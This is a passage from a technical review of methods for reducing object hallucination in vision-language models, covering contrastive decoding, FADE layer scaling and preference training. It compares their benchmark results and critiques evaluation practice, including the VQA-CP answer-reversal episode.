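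A useful correction would push the answer towards "no" when the object is absent and leave it unchanged when the object is present. In *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) checked this on 9,000 POPE questions with LLaVA-1.5-7B. For the questions the model had answered "yes", they measured how far each method moved the answer in log-odds (the score of "yes" minus the score of "no"). On average, VCD moved it 3.3 points further towards "yes" when the object was absent and 3.6 points when it was present, and it reinforced 96.5% of the hallucinations.

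They also replaced VCD's correction with one number, the same for every question and picture. The best number gave 86.9% accuracy, against 85.5% for greedy decoding, and beat all three contrastive methods they tested. However, they picked it by its score on the test itself, which gives it an advantage.

Bendre and colleagues conclude that the corrections carry no information about hallucination. That is fair for VCD but too strong for self-introspective decoding (SID), another method they tested, whose second run keeps only the parts of the picture that the model ranks as least important. SID moved answers towards "yes" by 1.6 points for absent objects and 3.1 points for present ones. When a hallucination was compared with a correct "yes", SID had moved the hallucination less about 69% of the time. SID therefore distinguishes the two to some extent, but it pushes both towards "yes", which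 is the wrong direction for removing hallucinations.

### Descriptions instead of yes-or-no questions

POPE is a poor test of a method meant for long descriptions, where the model's own words accumulate. Bendre and colleagues therefore had three models describe 500 MSCOCO pictures. The table shows the percentage of descriptions that mentioned an object not in the picture.

| Decoding | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
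|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| Sampling with VCD and its cutoff | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| Sampling with the cutoff alone | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

The cutoff works better without the subtraction. When the researchers replaced VCD's subtraction with random numbers, LLaVA-1.5 also did better, at 51.4%. Because the random numbers were small, this version was probably close to using the cutoff alone.

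Other experiments suggest that some contrasts do more. In Zhao and colleagues' comparison, all the corrected versions apparently used the same cutoff, so the cutoff can't explain why contrasting with another picture worked so much better than contrasting with no picture. Their best result, 43.8%, is below the roughly 50% that greedy decoding reached in two other studies of the same model, LLaVA-1.5. The model also mentioned slightly more of the objects that were present, so it hadn't simply become more cautious. A direct comparison with greedy decoding would settle whether the improvement is real.

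*FADE* reports results for VCD with greedy decoding used for every method. VCD raised the hallucination rate in descriptions from 49.8% to 58.6% in LLaVA-1.5, and also raised it in mPLUG-Owl2 and InternVL3. But it lowered the rate from 36.6% to 32.4% in Qwen2.5-VL and from 57.4% to 26.6% in Qwen3-VL.

VCD seems to have achieved the large drop in Qwen3-VL mostly by making the model name fewer objects. The share of mentioned objects that were absent fell only from 10.3% to 8.0%. If errors were independent, these figures would mean that the average description went from about eight objects to about four. The same calculation for Qwen2.5-VL gives between four and five objects both with and without VCD, so shorter lists can't explain its smaller improvement. That improvement is the best evidence in these results that VCD sometimes helps.

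### Turning down one layer

The method that gives *FADE* its name doesn't subtract a second run. It builds on the finding that feed-forward layers pushed towards the wrong answer in hallucinated cases. FADE multiplies the output of one such layer by 1 − α, where α is the share it removes:

new vector = vector after attention + (1 − α) × feed-forward output

If the layer adds a prior to the evidence that attention has collected, reducing the layer's output should leave that evidence intact. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, removing 60% of the output at layer 18 changed accuracy on POPE only slightly compared with greedy decoding. Accuracy rose from 88.5% to 89.2% on the random MSCOCO questions and from 85.1% to 85.2% on the adversarial ones, but fell by 0.4 and 0.9 points on adversarial questions about two other image sets.

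The share of descriptions that mentioned an object not in the image fell from 49.8% to 46.6%, but the share of real objects mentioned also fell, from 80.6% to 78.7%. InstructBLIP benefited more, with descriptions mentioning absent objects falling from 63.4% to 49.2% and little loss of real objects. Among newer models, Qwen3-VL improved by 1.6 points, Qwen2.5-VL didn't change, and InternVL3 got worse.

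The best setting also depended on the task. It removed 60% of the layer's output for POPE, all of a later layer's output for descriptions, and 2% of the layer's output for MME, a broad test of visual skills. The small reduction for MME suggests that the layer also does work the model needs, since a layer that contained only an unwanted prior would be safe to turn down for every task.

### A warning from an older test

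Researchers had already seen how a method could score well on a test of language priors without making better use of images. In 2018, a team rearranged the VQA questions into a dataset, VQA-CP, in which the usual answers to each type of question differed between training and test. A network that had learned to answer "tennis" to every question about sport would do badly on the test set.

But anyone who knew how the dataset worked could exploit the reversal. Suppose "yes" is right for 90% of certain questions in training and "no" is right for 90% of them in the test. A network that learns to avoid the common training answer will score 90% on those questions without using the image. In 2020, Teney and colleagues showed that many published methods relied on knowing about the reversal, and that random answers beat the best of them on some types of question. Researchers had also used the test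 questions to choose between versions of their methods.

VCD's success on POPE is similar. Many models answer "yes" too rarely on that test, so a method that adds "yes" answers will appear to improve their vision. A gain is more convincing if it also appears on tests with a different balance of answers. In Yin and colleagues' experiments, VCD's gain did not carry over to MME, where it lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's perception score from 1,475 to 1,390 with greedy decoding.

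### Training on better and worse examples

Developers can also use direct preference optimisation to train a model to prefer answers that fit the picture. The penalty for each pair of examples is

−log σ(b × (gain of the better example − gain of the worse example))

A gain is the rise in an answer's log-probability since this training began, b is a constant, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The penalty falls when the better example gains more than the worse one.

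Favero and colleagues trained LLaVA to prefer answers generated with M3ID over answers it generated without the picture. The percentage of hallucinated objects in its captions fell by 28% relative to the original model. M3ID alone reduced it by 25%, so most of the improvement did not require training.

Two answers differ in wording as well as accuracy, so a model can reduce the penalty by learning which style to prefer. Chen and Li's results point to this problem. Luo and colleagues, who created the ViLP test, designed Image-DPO to avoid it. They keep the question and answer the same and pair a suitable picture with a corrupted one. If training raises the answer's log-probability by 2 with both pictures, the gains cancel, so the penalty stays the same. The model can reduce it only by responding to the difference between the pictures.

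This prevents the model from learning from the text alone, and Luo and colleagues report improvements in LLaVA-1.5 and Cambrian. But the model may not learn to check for particular objects. It could satisfy the objective by becoming less confident whenever a picture looks blurred or damaged, which wouldn't help it notice that a fork is missing from a clear photograph.

Khayatan and colleagues' method, HalluVL-DPO, trains a model on pairs of grounded and hallucinated responses. LLaVA-1.5-7B trained this way rejected most of the false assumptions in the HalluScope questions. This result is weak evidence about the language prior, because a model can learn to check users' assumptions and still predict forks beside knives.

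The ORIC-Bench paper used reinforcement fine-tuning, in which the model tries out answers and training rewards the right ones. It trained Qwen3-VL-8B on just 600 questions about objects in unexpected scenes. The model improved on ORIC-Bench and on two other tests: AMBER, which includes both descriptions and yes-or-no questions, and HallusionBench, which includes illusions and edited charts. VCD lacked this kind of transfer on MME. The better scores don't show whether the training worked by improving the model's attention to small objects, changing when it says "yes", or weakening its context prior.

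To find out which influence changed, researchers would need to run the model with and without the picture, both before and after training, as Chen and Li did for ordinary instruction tuning.

### When the prior is worth keeping

*LanP* (2025) tests cases where knowing which things usually appear together should help. It contains 340 questions about 170 pictures, some of which show partly hidden objects. Many of the 25 models tested, including GPT-4 Turbo, answered fewer than half of the questions about hidden objects correctly. The study concludes that their language priors were often too weak to help. Poor vision could also explain the low scores, since partly hidden objects are hard to recognise, but the test does show that models should not ignore the prior in every picture.

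Suppose a napkin covers most of a fork, and the visible handle looks slightly more like a spoon's, by 2 to 1. If forks are four times as common in that position, "fork" is still the better answer, by 2 to 1. Contrastive decoding with a = 1 counts the handle's evidence twice and produces a tie. With a = 2, a value within the range used in cross-image decoding, it favors "spoon" by 2 to 1. The rule is risky when visual evidence is weak, because it treats that evidence as strong. If the napkin covers the whole object and the picture gives no clue, the two runs should agree and the subtraction should change nothing.

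The most common drawback in practice is that the model reports fewer real objects. When Ren and colleagues applied NoLan with a = 1 to InstructBLIP-7B, it recognised 73.6% of the objects present in POPE's random version, compared with 79.2% with ordinary sampling. With a = 3, it recognised 68.9%. The share of its "yes" answers that were correct rose from 82% to 98%, but missed objects may matter more to a user who wants to know whether a road is clear.

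Cross-image decoding also made newer models mention fewer real objects. In Qwen2-VL, it lowered the share of descriptions that mentioned an absent object from 53.8% to 35.0%, but the share of real objects mentioned fell from 69.4% to 60.5%. The proportion of named objects that were absent fell only from 10.0% to 9.2%. The trade-off is clearest with VISTA, a method that steers a model's internal values towards the picture. In *FADE*'s comparison, VISTA cut the share of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions that mentioned an absent object from 49.8% to 19.2%, while the share of real objects mentioned fell from 80.6% to 62.6%.

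Suppressing the prior can also hurt skills that have little to do with object hallucination. NoLan-Plus raised LLaVA-1.5's overall score on MMBench from 63.4 to 65.8, but lowered its scores in three of the six categories. InstructBLIP's counting score on MME fell from 75 to 65.
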